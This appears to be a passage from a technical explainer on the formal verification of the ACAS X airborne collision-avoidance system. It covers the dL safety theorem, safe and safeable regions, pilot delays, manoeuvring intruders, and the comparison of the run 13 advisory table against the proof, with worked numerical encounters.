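The vertical motion is unchanged, so the whole encounter fits into a side view, where the puck is a rectangle. Jeannin and colleagues proved the reduction in KeYmaera. It is exact under their assumptions and leaves one horizontal position to track instead of two, which simplifies the later arithmetic.

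### The lowest path that complies

Suppose an upward advisory has been issued and the ownship's vertical speed v is still below the target vertical speed vₜ. The analysis is easier if motion is measured relative to the intruder, so that only the ownship moves. The ownship then approaches horizontally at the closing speed rᵥ, and v and vₜ are vertical speeds relative to the intruder. If the intruder is flying level, v and vₜ are unchanged.

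The least that the pilot may do is accelerate at exactly the minimum, aₘ = g/4, and stop accelerating on reaching vₜ. This takes (vₜ − v)/aₘ seconds. During that time the ownship follows a parabola, and after t seconds its height is

hₙ = vt + aₘt²/2

From then on it climbs in a straight line:

hₙ = vₜt − (vₜ − v)²/(2aₘ)

The last term is the height lost by not starting at the target speed. Jeannin and colleagues call this path the nominal trajectory.

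A complying pilot can never be below the nominal trajectory. While the ownship's vertical speed is under the target, it must increase at aₘ or faster, and once it reaches the target it may not fall below it again. The ownship is therefore always climbing at least as fast as on the nominal trajectory. So an intruder that stays below or to the side of the puck all along the nominal trajectory is safe from every complying path. The safe region is the set of positions where this is true. The argument for downward advisories is the mirror image.

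### A worked encounter

Suppose that the ownship is level and receives the advisory to climb at 25 ft/s. A level intruder is 4,000 ft ahead, and the aircraft are closing at 200 ft/s. They come within 500 ft horizontally after 3,500/200 = 17.5 seconds. Climbing at 25 ft/s from the start would take the ownship up 437.5 ft in that time. The acceleration costs it 25²/(2 × 8.04) = 38.9 ft, and the bottom of the puck is another 100 ft lower. The advisory is safe if the intruder's height above the ownship, measured when the advisory comes, is less than

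437.5 − 38.9 − 100 ≈ 299 ft

The critical moment is when the aircraft come within horizontal range, because the ownship keeps climbing throughout the five seconds they remain there.

An intruder 250 ft above is inside the safe region. The ownship climbs through the intruder's height after about 11.6 seconds, with about 1,690 ft of horizontal distance left, and is 149 ft above it when they come within range. The two aircraft would still have missed each other by 250 ft if neither had manoeuvred. The theorem identifies safe advisories, which can include unnecessary ones like this climb.

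An intruder 350 ft above is outside the region because a pilot who flies the nominal trajectory would be only 49 ft from it when the aircraft came within range. An intruder 700 ft above is outside too, even though the nominal trajectory passes well below it, because the advisory also permits a climb at 1,800 ft/min. A pilot who accelerates at g/4 and climbs at that rate would be 81 ft below the intruder at the end of the five seconds.

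The limit depends strongly on time. It falls from 299 ft to 80 ft when the closing speed rises from 200 ft/s to 400 ft/s. At 200 ft/s, a climb is no longer safe even against an intruder at the same height once the aircraft are within about 1,610 ft, or eight seconds, of each other.

The formula accounts for a steady climb by the intruder, lowering the limit to 124 ft for a climb of 10 ft/s, but it does not account for a change in the intruder's vertical speed. If the level intruder at 250 ft starts to climb at 10 ft/s just as the advisory comes, it is at 425 ft when the ownship reaches 399 ft. The theorem does not exclude the resulting NMAC. A climb of 10 ft/s is only 600 ft/min, which an airliner might begin at any time for ordinary reasons.

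### The model as a formula

Written out, the safe region L for an upward advisory is the set of intruder positions (r, h) that satisfy this condition, where h is now the height of the intruder above the ownship:

for every time t ≥ 0: |r − rᵥt| > rₚ or h − hₙ(t) < −hₚ

Here rₚ is the radius of the puck and hₚ is half its height. Jeannin and colleagues call this the implicit formulation because it describes the region through the trajectory, without giving the region's border explicitly. Their full version has three "for every" quantifiers, over the time and the two coordinates of the ownship.

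The theorem itself is a formula of differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. It has eight lines:

1. `rₚ ≥ 0 ∧ hₚ > 0 ∧ rᵥ ≥ 0 ∧ aₘ > 0 ∧` The sizes and speeds, which all remain symbols, have sensible signs.
2. `(w = −1 ∨ w = 1) ∧ L(r, h, v, w, vₜ) →` An advisory is in force and the intruder is in its safe region. The arrow means that the rest of the formula has to hold only for encounters that start this way.
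3. `[ ( ( ?true ∪` The square bracket means "after every possible run of the following program". The symbol ∪ is a free choice between two options. The first option, a test that always succeeds, is to keep the present advisory.
4. `(w := −1 ∪ w := 1); vₜ := ∗;` The second option is a new advisory, with either sign and any number at all as its target.
5. `?L(r, h, v, w, vₜ); advisory := (w, vₜ) );` The new advisory has to be safe in the present state. If it fails this test, the run ends there and does not count. If it passes, it goes to the pilot.
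6. `a := ∗;` The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration.
7. `{r′ = −rᵥ, h′ = −v, v′ = a & w·v ≥ w·vₜ ∨ w·a ≥ aₘ}` The aircraft fly on for any length of time. The distance shrinks at the closing speed, the intruder's relative height falls as the ownship climbs, and the vertical speed changes at the chosen rate. The part after "&" allows this motion only while the pilot complies, either by having reached the target speed or by accelerating towards it at aₘ or more.
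8. `)* ] (|r| > rₚ ∨ |h| > hₚ)` The star repeats everything since line 3 any number of times. At the end, the intruder is outside the puck.

Since the motion in line 7 can stop at any moment, "at the end of every run" amounts to "at all times".

Because of the free choices, the theorem covers any controller whose advisories always pass the test, whatever the source of its table. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) describe this as a general way of working in dL, in which engineers prove a permissive program safe and then show that a more concrete one does only what the permissive one could do.

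The formula does not cover flights that its tests exclude, such as those in which the pilot ignores the advisory, which line 7 rules out. It would also be true, but useless, if no state met condition L. A proof of the formula shows that the region is safe, but somebody has to check separately that the region is large enough to be useful.

Jeannin and colleagues did not prove that L is as large as possible, and they give a case where it is not. The aircraft are flying apart, exactly 500 ft apart horizontally, and the intruder is more than 100 ft higher. The formula rejects an upward advisory there, though the ownship could reach the intruder only by climbing instantaneously. Apart from such borderline cases, L seems to be close to the largest region possible in this model. A pilot who follows the nominal trajectory, or climbs harder, can hit almost any intruder that L excludes. Some of those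 climbs would be beyond any real aircraft, but the model's assumptions allow them, so a better formula for L would not help.

### Why the proof uses one form and the check another

A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each pass through the loop and implies the result. Here the invariant can be that the intruder is in the safe region. Line 2 establishes this at the start. Setting t = 0 in the implicit formulation shows that an intruder in the region is outside the puck now. The remaining step is to show that the intruder stays in the region while the pilot complies. After a few seconds of compliant flight, the ownship is at or above the old nominal trajectory and climbing at least as fast as that trajectory requires. The new nominal trajectory starts from there and is nowhere lower than the rest of the old one, so an intruder that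 was clear below the old trajectory is still clear below the new one.

This argument is short because the implicit formulation is written in terms of the trajectory. That also makes the formulation hard to use for checking a table, since a computer cannot try every t. The check needs a formula without quantifiers, which a program can evaluate as true or false for each state. Jeannin and colleagues derived this explicit formulation by hand.

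An intruder at distance r is within horizontal range of the ownship from time (r − rₚ)/rᵥ to time (r + rₚ)/rᵥ. It is safe if it is below the lowest point that the puck reaches in that interval. If the ownship is sinking throughout the interval, the lowest point comes at the end, when the rear edge of the puck passes the intruder. If it is climbing throughout, the lowest point comes at the beginning, with the front edge. For an ownship that is descending when the advisory to climb comes, this gives five stretches:

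| Distance r | What sets the limit | The intruder is safe if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| Less than −rₚ | Nothing, since the aircraft have passed each other | Any height is safe |
| From −rₚ to −rₚ − rᵥv/aₘ | Lower rear corner, on the way down | aₘ(r + rₚ)²/(2rᵥ²) + v(r + rₚ)/rᵥ − hₚ |
| From there to rₚ − rᵥv/aₘ | Lower edge, at the bottom of the parabola | −v²/(2aₘ) − hₚ |
| From there to rₚ + rᵥ(vₜ − v)/aₘ | Lower front corner, still accelerating | aₘ(r − rₚ)²/(2rᵥ²) + v(r − rₚ)/rᵥ − hₚ |
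| Beyond that | Lower front corner, at the target speed | vₜ(r − rₚ)/rᵥ − (vₜ − v)²/(2aₘ) − hₚ |

The last row also applies to the worked encounter and gives the 299 ft directly. If the ownship had been descending at 25 ft/s instead of flying level, the same row would give 182 ft, because the aircraft would first have to stop descending.

Two more cases cover advisories whose target is a descent, such as "do not descend at more than 2,000 ft/min". The nominal trajectory then never stops descending, and the rear corner sets the limit throughout. The full formula also multiplies through by rᵥ to remove the divisions, so it still works when the horizontal distance between the two aircraft stays the same.

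An error in any row would make the check approve a dangerous advisory or reject a safe one. Jeannin and colleagues therefore used KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera, to prove that the implicit and explicit formulations are equivalent for all values of the variables that satisfy the sign conditions in the first two lines of the theorem. They then proved that the theorem still holds when the explicit formulation replaces L. The explicit formula, which the checking program evaluates, therefore has the same guarantee as the implicit one, which suits the proof.

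### What the prover does and what people did

A prover of this kind breaks the formula into simpler ones. It splits a claim about a choice into one claim for each option, and reduces a claim about a sequence to a claim about what holds after the first part. The user supplies the loop invariant. Once the programs and differential equations have been eliminated, only inequalities between real numbers remain, and these must hold for all values of the variables.

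Like Isabelle/HOL, KeYmaera X checks logical steps with a small core, about 2,000 lines of code. Users write tactics, small scripts that tell the prover what to try next. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the core accept a false one. The remaining inequalities are a weak point. Jeannin and colleagues sent them to Mathematica, a large commercial program, so their proof also depends on Mathematica's answers being correct.

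Mathematica settles such questions by quantifier elimination, which rewrites a statement containing "for every" or "there is" as an equivalent one without those phrases. The method always works in principle, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so one more variable may square it. Jeannin and colleagues had formulas with 18 variables and spent most of their effort simplifying the arithmetic by hand until the computer could finish it. They began by proving the explicit region safe directly, which was much harder than proving the implicit region safe and then proving the two regions equivalent.

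Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first proved the theorem in KeYmaera, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), and the 2016 paper gives the proof in KeYmaera X. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin estimate in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) that the proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human work. This estimate is rough but probably well informed, since Jeannin led the original project.

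### Building the region automatically

Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin aimed to automate the step from the implicit to the explicit formulation. Their active corner method works for any convex polygon that moves along a known path in a plane without rotating. As in the table above, the border of the region the polygon sweeps out is mostly made up of the paths of two opposite corners, called the active corners. Which corners are active depends on how the slope of the path compares with the slopes of the polygon's sides. Where the active corners change, the border follows a side of the polygon, so the method adds a copy of the polygon at each of those points.

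With symbols for all the parameters, their program produced a region for an ACAS X climb in 0.57 seconds. The time saved is less than this suggests, because the hundreds of hours also went into the proof of safety, which the method does not attempt. Mathematica's own quantifier elimination took 1.1 seconds on the same example. This seems to conflict with the 2016 paper, which says that elimination could not produce the explicit region in reasonable time. The results probably differ because the later test used a single kind of climb, with the time variable already removed, while the full formula has to cover every kind of advisory and starting speed.

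The new method did much better on paths with turns, where Mathematica usually failed to finish within eight hours. In one case, a drone's turning manoeuvre, Mathematica returned a wrong answer after about 40 minutes. This shows that such proofs also assume the arithmetic behind them is correct, though it does not cast direct doubt on the ACAS X proof, whose inequalities are of a simpler type.

The program that finds the active corners was backed only by a proof on paper. *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, 2026) added machine-checked certificates. For a given path and rectangle, a program writes a theorem stating that every obstacle the rectangle would hit fails the quantifier-free test, and a proof of that theorem. PVS, a proof assistant that NASA has long used for air traffic software, then checks the proof. As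 with the certificates for MDP solvers, the program that produces the certificates can remain unverified.

Their running example shows why this is useful. A rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high moves with its centre on the parabola y = x². When its centre is at (1.5, 2.25), it covers an obstacle at (0, 2). But at x = 0, the paths of the active corners pass through heights 3 and 5. The obstacle is below both paths, not between them, so the simple test wrongly classifies it as safe. The extra copy of the rectangle at the bottom of the parabola reaches only up to y = 1, so it misses the obstacle too.

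The remedy is to treat each stretch of the path separately and hold it level beyond its end. For the rising half of the parabola, the lower corner's path then passes through −1 instead of 3, so the obstacle at height 2 lies between −1 and 5. The 2022 paper already included this rule, but only as a precaution for paths made of several pieces. When Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues reached cases they could not prove in PVS, they discovered that a single smooth curve needs the rule too. An ownship that descends and then climbs follows a curve of this shape, and using a region without the rule would have meant approving advisories that lead to a collision.

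Generating a certificate took less than a second in their ten examples, and checking it took between 8 and 65 seconds. The certificates cover only rectangles, and every quantity must be a specific number. ACAS X would therefore need a separate certificate for each combination of speeds and advisory. Even for head-on encounters, the table's 187 closing speeds, 625 pairs of vertical speeds and 16 advisories make up to 1.87 million combinations. The symbolic theorem covers them all at once. The certificate method suits cases where the paths are few and known in advance. Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues demonstrated it on the planned paths of two aircraft approaching an airport.

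### Changing a model without starting again

Prebet and Platzer reduced a different part of the work, which was replacing one formulation with the other inside the theorem after Jeannin and colleagues had proved the two equivalent. The equivalence holds only under certain conditions, such as a positive minimum acceleration. The prover's rule for swapping equivalent formulas did not support conditions, so somebody had to carry them through the loop, the choice and the sequence by hand, which took more than 200 tactics.

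Their method uses an extension of dL that can state that one program refines another, meaning that every outcome of the first is a possible outcome of the second. If the original program is safe, any program that refines it is also safe. The user changes one line, here the test in line 5, and the prover works out what has to be true at that point for the change to be a refinement. For ACAS X, the user only has to show that the conditions still hold whenever the program reaches the test, which is easy because they concern constants and the sign w. The proof shrank to 16 tactics.

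The same technique can turn an idealised controller into one that runs on a clock, as real software does. Prebet and Platzer's example is a car that has to stop before a given point. If the controller can act at any instant, a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² may accelerate until it is 40 m from the point. If the controller acts only once a second and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it has to stop accelerating 69.4 m from the point. The user proves that the new margin is sufficient, and the prover transfers the rest of the safety proof.

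AI systems that write machine-checked proofs can take over much of the remaining work, because a small core like that of KeYmaera X checks every step regardless of its source. The modeller still has to decide how hard pilots accelerate and whether the intruder may manoeuvre, because a proof about an unrealistic encounter would also pass the check.

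## How does the proof allow for slow pilots, later corrections and a manoeuvring intruder?

The basic theorem assumes that the pilot reacts at once, that each advisory must be safe even if no other follows it, and that the intruder never changes speed. Jeannin and colleagues relaxed the first two assumptions themselves, and later work relaxed the third.

### A pilot who reacts late

The ACAS X design work gives pilots 5 seconds to start following a first advisory and 3 seconds for one that strengthens it. During this delay, δ, the ownship may move in any way that keeps its vertical acceleration within a limit b, usually g/2.

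If the advisory is to climb, the worst case is a pilot who accelerates downwards at b for the whole delay. If the ownship's initial vertical speed is v, then after δ seconds its height relative to its starting point is vδ − bδ²/2 and its vertical speed is v − bδ. The nominal trajectory starts from there, and the intruder has to stay clear of the puck along both parts of the path. In the theorem, a clock counts down from δ, and the pilot has to comply only once it reaches zero.

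In the earlier worked encounter, a level ownship receives the advisory to climb at 25 ft/s, with a level intruder 4,000 ft ahead and a closing speed of 200 ft/s. A delay changes the heights at which the climb is provably safe:

| Delay δ | Acceleration b during the delay | The climb is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | less than 299 ft above |
| 5 s | None | less than 174 ft above |
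| 5 s | g/6 | more than 21 ft below |
| 5 s | g/3 | more than 306 ft below |
| 5 s | g/2 | more than 678 ft below |

In the last row, the pilot hears "climb" but first pushes the aircraft into a descent of more than 4,800 ft/min. Jeannin and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. But assuming no acceleration would be too optimistic, because the pilot may be starting a descent just as the advisory comes.

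The theorem still does not cover a pilot who never responds, and its assumptions about pilots differ from those in the optimiser's model. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's reconstruction of that model, about 40% of pilots are not yet complying after 5 seconds.

### One more second of silence

"Clear of conflict" gives the pilot no instruction, so it cannot be safe in the same sense as a climb. Its safety depends on whether the system can safely wait to issue an instruction. If the next advisory can come ε seconds later, waiting has the same effect as a slower pilot. Jeannin and colleagues therefore accept "clear of conflict" if at least one advisory would be safe with a pilot delay of δ + ε. For ACAS X, ε is one second.

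Suppose b is g/6 and the intruder in the worked encounter is 50 ft above the ownship. A descent at 1,500 ft/min is provably safe if the intruder is more than 21 ft above, so the system can still issue one now. With a delay of 6 seconds instead of 5, the intruder would have to be more than 112 ft above for a descent to be safe. A climb would be safe only against an intruder below the ownship. "Clear of conflict" therefore fails the test, and the system must alert.

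### Why "safe for ever" is too strict

Both conditions assume that the pilot will follow an advisory for the rest of the encounter. But to avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with "clear of conflict" or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows. When Jeannin and colleagues presented their first results, the ACAS X designers objected that the condition was too restrictive. The system would have corrected many of the failing advisories in time.

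Jeannin and colleagues call an advisory safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. The safeable region is the set of states where this holds. In the worked encounter, "do not descend" is unsafe if the intruder is 50 ft above, because a pilot can comply by staying level until the aircraft meet. It is still safeable, because the aircraft take 17.5 seconds to come within horizontal range, which leaves time to order a climb.

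### Building the safeable region

Judging a correction requires knowing where the ownship could be when the correction takes effect. For an upward advisory, the basic model gives only the lowest complying path. Jeannin and colleagues added a maximum acceleration, usually g/2, and a maximum vertical speed, usually 10,000 ft/min, to get the highest path as well. A pilot who is already climbing faster than the maximum need not slow down but may not speed up. Every complying path then lies between the lowest and highest paths. An intruder is safe if it stays below the puck along the lowest path or above the puck along the highest path.

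The next step is to cut both paths off after ε seconds, which here is the time until the second advisory takes effect. This gives bounded-time safety, which is of little use alone because the aircraft may be about to collide when the time runs out. The theorem for it also has a gap, because if no advisory passes the test after ε seconds, the modelled run stops and so cannot end in a collision.

To close the gap, Jeannin and colleagues added a second advisory to the end of each path. The lowest path continues with the strongest available strengthening, and the highest with the strongest reversal, which is a descent if the first advisory was upward. The second advisory must be safe for ever in the original sense. A state is in the region if the intruder stays below the puck along the entire lowest path, or above it along the entire highest path.

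Suppose the system in the worked encounter issues "do not descend" and can replace it after 5 seconds with a climb or descent at 2,500 ft/min. The pilot accelerates at g/4 to follow the second advisory.

- On the lowest path, the ownship stays level for 5 seconds and then climbs. It has gained 413 ft when the aircraft come within range, so the intruder has to be less than 313 ft above its starting height.
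- On the highest path, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/2 for 5 seconds, which takes the ownship to 201 ft and a climb of 80 ft/s. Even after the reversal, it is 578 ft up when the aircraft come within range. The intruder has to be more than 678 ft up.

Without a later correction, "do not descend" would be safe only against an intruder more than 100 ft below, but with one it is acceptable at every height except between 313 and 678 ft.

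Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a system which issues only safeable advisories never allows an NMAC in the model. The pilot in this model reacts at once, as in the basic theorem. They expected that the system would always find another safeable advisory when it needed one, but had not formally proved this.

They also point out that their formula rejects some states that the system could handle, because it requires one follow-up, chosen in advance, to work for every path the pilot might fly. ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, after measuring what the pilot did.

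In the last example, an intruder 500 ft above the ownship is such a case. A pilot who has stayed level can safely descend but not climb, and one who has climbed as hard as possible can safely keep climbing but not descend. For every path in between, a climb or a descent works. The formula still rejects the state, because neither works for all paths. This makes the region smaller than it could be but does not let a dangerous advisory through.

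### An intruder with its own pilot

In all these models, as in the basic theorem, the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, so an intruder that starts to climb along with the ownship can still cause an NMAC.

The old theorem would be false if the intruder could accelerate freely, because it has to hold for every combination of free choices, including a determined intruder and an ownship pilot who does the bare minimum. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) therefore replaces the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which two players make separate choices. Its theorem states that the ownship has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing its acceleration that prevents an NMAC whatever the other player does.

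The other player controls the intruder and also decides which of the permitted advisories the system issues, so the result still covers any table whose advisories pass the test. Cleaveland and colleagues expressed this in differential game logic, which extends dL with an operator that marks which player makes a choice.

In the vertical model, the intruder can accelerate at up to c in either direction and change its acceleration at any time. The ownship has to choose its acceleration first, since ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. The winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate at aₘ + c until the vertical speed relative to the intruder reaches the target, and at c after that. Whatever the intruder does, the ownship gains relative height at least as fast as on the old nominal trajectory, so the formula for the safe region stays the same.

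Suppose that in the worked encounter the intruder starts 250 ft above the ownship and accelerates upwards at 1 ft/s² from the moment the advisory comes. A pilot who complies with the climb as gently as allowed is within 5 ft of the intruder's height when the aircraft come within range. The winning strategy gives a separation of 149 ft, the same as against a level intruder, but the ownship has to be climbing at about 2,550 ft/min by then. The advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more allows this rate but doesn't require it. Under the old theorem every complying pilot was safe, but the new one establishes only that a safe way of flying exists, and a pilot who doesn't know the strategy may not find it.

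Another of the models lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum, by turning or by changing its ground speed, but does not let it turn round and chase the ownship. The safe region must therefore cover every closing speed in that range. The fastest approach is the worst case for a steady climb, but a slow approach is worse for an advisory that lets the ownship sink relative to the intruder, because the intruder can hold back until the ownship has sunk to its height. Such an advisory cannot be safe indefinitely unless the aircraft have already passed each other.

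Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven theorems in KeYmaera X:

| Kind of safety | What the intruder can change | Proof steps written by hand | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advisory, for ever | Nothing | 163 | 18 s |
| One advisory, for ever | Vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| One advisory, for ever | Closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
| Bounded time | Nothing | 540 | 112 s |
| Bounded time | Vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
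| Safeable | Nothing | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Safeable | Vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Allowing later corrections added far more work than the manoeuvring intruder did. The last proof is shorter than the one before it because experience with the earlier proof helped organise the many cases.

The two safeable theorems also address the question that Jeannin and colleagues left open, because the safeable region explicitly requires a safe follow-up to exist. However, any target speed counts as a follow-up, including climbs much faster than the 2,500 ft/min that ACAS X can order, so a comparison with the table would have to limit follow-ups to advisories that ACAS X can issue. None of the seven models includes a slow pilot, and none lets the intruder change both its vertical speed and its closing speed in the same encounter. Safeable regions for an intruder that manoeuvres horizontally were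 left for future work.

### When the ownship turns

ACAS Xu orders uncrewed aircraft to turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, by Adler and Jeannin, derives a safe region for a turn in the same two forms as for a climb. The ownship, surrounded by a circular buffer of radius rₚ, flies an arc of radius R through a given angle of less than 90 degrees and then continues straight. The buffer sweeps out a curved band between R − rₚ and R + rₚ from the centre of the turn during the arc, and a straight band afterwards.

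At 200 ft/s, a turn of 3 degrees per second has a radius of about 3,820 ft. With a 500 ft buffer, the ownship clears an obstacle dead ahead if it starts the turn more than 2,017 ft away and turns through at least 28 degrees. That distance is about 10 seconds of flight. At 1.5 degrees per second, the ownship needs to start the turn about 2,810 ft away, or 14 seconds before it would reach the obstacle.

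This result is much weaker than the vertical one. The intruder has to be stationary, like a mast or a hovering drone, and the ownship has to turn immediately. ACAS Xu also specifies a rate of turn but not the final angle that the formula needs. Adler and Jeannin proved the implicit form in KeYmaera X, but they had only a geometric argument that the explicit form was equivalent, and the machine-checked proof was still in progress. They proposed a safeable region to deal with the delay and the missing angle. In their sketch, the ownship first flies between an inner and an outer arc, then turns as sharply as it can in either direction.

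The active corner method of Kheterpal and colleagues could supply the explicit form only if a polygon took the place of the round buffer.

*Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) gives an example with two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder flies at constant velocity, and a controller switches the ownship between flying straight and turning. The proof rules out a collision only in the sense that the two aircraft never occupy the same point. Real aircraft could meet that condition and still hit each other, so the result would need a buffer before it could be compared with ACAS Xu.

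*Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) models two aircraft that can both turn. Each follows an arc and then a straight line. The arc's radius, the final direction and the speed are unknown but lie within given ranges, and the speed can vary throughout. The method either shows that the paths cannot lead to a collision or gives a cautious estimate of when and where one could occur. Kouskoulas and colleagues checked the underlying geometry and timing in the proof assistant Coq, with about 40,000 lines of proof scripts.

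The aim was to combine turns with climbs and descents. For example, if the aircraft can be close horizontally only between 15 and 25 seconds from now, they need vertical separation only during those 10 seconds. An existing verified method can check the vertical part, but according to Cleaveland and colleagues it must be given the intruder's whole sequence of manoeuvres in advance.

### Fewer states with a safe answer

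Every extra path that the proof allows can remove states from the safe region. Jeannin and colleagues measured this effect for pilot delay on the ACAS X grid. Of the roughly 196 billion grid states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", 10.42 billion had no available advisory that was provably safe, even with an immediate response. A 5-second delay with almost no acceleration raised the number to 10.96 billion, and the same delay with accelerations of up to g/2 raised it to 13.46 billion. Most of the increase therefore comes from what the pilot might do during the delay rather than from the lost time.

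A more agile intruder has a similar effect if the ownship's acceleration is limited. Suppose the ownship in the worked encounter can accelerate at no more than g/4. Against an intruder limited to g/8, it is guaranteed only g/8 of relative acceleration, and the 299 ft limit falls to 260 ft. As the intruder's limit approaches g/4, the relative height the ownship is guaranteed to gain approaches zero. The climb is then provably safe only if the intruder is already more than 100 ft below.

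## How is the table compared with the proof, and what did the comparison find?

Jeannin and colleagues compared run 13 of the ACAS X table with the proof by evaluating the explicit formula for the safe region at every combination of grid values.

### The procedure

For each combination, the program takes these steps:

1. Look up the cost of every available advisory and pick the advisory with the lowest cost, as the software on the aircraft would.
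2. Reduce the encounter to a head-on one and evaluate the explicit condition for that advisory.
3. If the condition holds, count the state as safe and go on to the next one.
4. If it fails, evaluate the condition for every other advisory available in that state.
5. If at least one of them passes, record a counterexample. If none does, record an unresolvable state.

A counterexample is therefore a state where the table's advisory fails the proved condition but another available advisory meets it. In an unresolvable state, no available advisory meets the condition, so a different table could not have passed either. Four of ACAS X's 16 ordinary advisories are available only to strengthen an earlier one.

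For "clear of conflict", the program traces two extreme paths instead. On one, the pilot accelerates upwards as hard as the model allows until a descent ordered one second later takes effect. The other is its mirror image. The two paths eventually cross, and "clear of conflict" fails if the intruder is in the area between them.

### 649 billion combinations

Seven quantities define a state:

| Quantity | Number of values | Range |
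|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Angle of the relative motion | 37 | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Height of the intruder above the ownship | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Vertical speed of the ownship | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | none, or one of 16 advisories, followed or not |

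The product is

101 × 187 × 37 × 45 × 25 × 25 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

The first three quantities index one sub-table and the other four belong to another, so the aircraft does not store an entry for every state. Any point in the first sub-table can occur with any combination of the other four quantities, which means there are about 17,000 times as many states as stored points.

Jeannin and colleagues could not check the two sub-tables separately, which would have been much faster, because the safety of an advisory depends on the horizontal and vertical situation together. They could not use symmetry either, because the table's entries need not mirror each other even when a climb in one encounter mirrors a descent in another.

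The 2016 paper's comparison took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. That is roughly 2,000 states per second on each core, if the eight days cover one pass through the grid.

### Results for single advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tried the method on run 12, the version of July 2014. They checked 4,461,600 head-on states in which no advisory was yet in force, assuming the pilot reacts at once. The program found 32,782 counterexamples and 11,524 unresolvable states, together about 1% of the total.

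The full comparison on run 13 followed in 2015, once with an immediate reaction and once with a delay of 3 seconds, during which the pilot may accelerate up or down at g/3:

| Result | Immediate reaction | 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unresolvable | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) |
| Counterexamples | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |

The first row also includes the states where nothing would have helped, so we can't conclude that the table is provably safe in 97.7% of states.

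Many of the safe states are also easy, because the aircraft will pass more than 500 ft apart horizontally whatever the advisory. This is true of about 84% of the grid's combinations of distance and angles. All the counterexamples are in the other 16%, where they make up about 15% of the states.

These percentages are not probabilities, because the grid is finest where the designers expected danger, and an ownship climbing at 10,000 ft/min counts as much as one in level flight. An airliner may spend years in the air without coming near any of the counterexamples, or it may meet one kind fairly often, and the count does not show which.

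Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because it checks the cutpoints but not the states between them.

### Results when later advisories count

The 2016 paper repeated the comparison with 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, using both the safe and the safeable condition. Each set combines one of four reaction times with one of four limits, from almost zero to g/2, on the pilot's acceleration before complying.

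Under the safe condition, which ignores later corrections, the check found between 14.79 and 15.45 billion counterexamples. That count is similar to the 2015 result, but the share is nearly 8% instead of 2.3% because the safe check covered only about 196 billion states. Jeannin and colleagues describe the states covered as those where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". However, each of the 33 advisory values accounts for less than 20 billion states, so the check must have included about ten advisory values.

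The safeable condition, which allows a later correction, reduced the counterexamples to between 31.6 and 898.7 million. This check covered all 649 billion states, so the share is between 0.005% and 0.14%. The counterexamples, in millions, were:

| Acceleration before complying | Follows 1st advisory at once, 2nd after 1 s | 1st after 1 s, 2nd after 2 s | 1st after 3 s, 2nd after 5 s | 1st after 5 s, 2nd after 7 s |
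|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| Up to g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| Up to g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| Up to g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

In the top row, the total number of states where the table's advisory fails rises from 11.30 to 11.67 billion as pilots get slower. The number of counterexamples falls, because a state stops being a counterexample when it has no good alternative left, but the number of unresolvable states rises from 11.03 to 11.64 billion. A comparison of two versions of a table therefore needs both the counterexample count and the unresolvable count.

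In the bottom row, the number of counterexamples increases once the delay is longer than a second. The condition then has to allow for a pilot who accelerates hard in the wrong direction for several seconds.

Across all 16 sets, the safeable check found between 11.03 and 14.23 billion unresolvable states. In most of these, 7.85 billion, the advisories are not the cause because the aircraft are already in an NMAC. The grid includes these states because eleven of its 101 distances are 500 ft or less and five of its 45 height differences are 100 ft or less. In the remaining 3 to 6 billion, the aircraft are not yet in an NMAC, but no available advisory provably prevents one.

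### An advisory that causes the collision

The most troubling counterexamples are those where the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had issued no advisory. In one, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing head-on at 200 ft/s. Their horizontal separation reaches zero after 20 seconds, and they are within horizontal range of each other from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds. The intruder starts 600 ft above the ownship and is descending at 25 ft/s, while the ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s.

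Without an advisory, the height difference changes by 58 ft every second. When the aircraft meet it is

600 − 58 × 20 = −560 ft

so the ownship passes 560 ft above the intruder. Even at the start of the five seconds, the separation is 415 ft.

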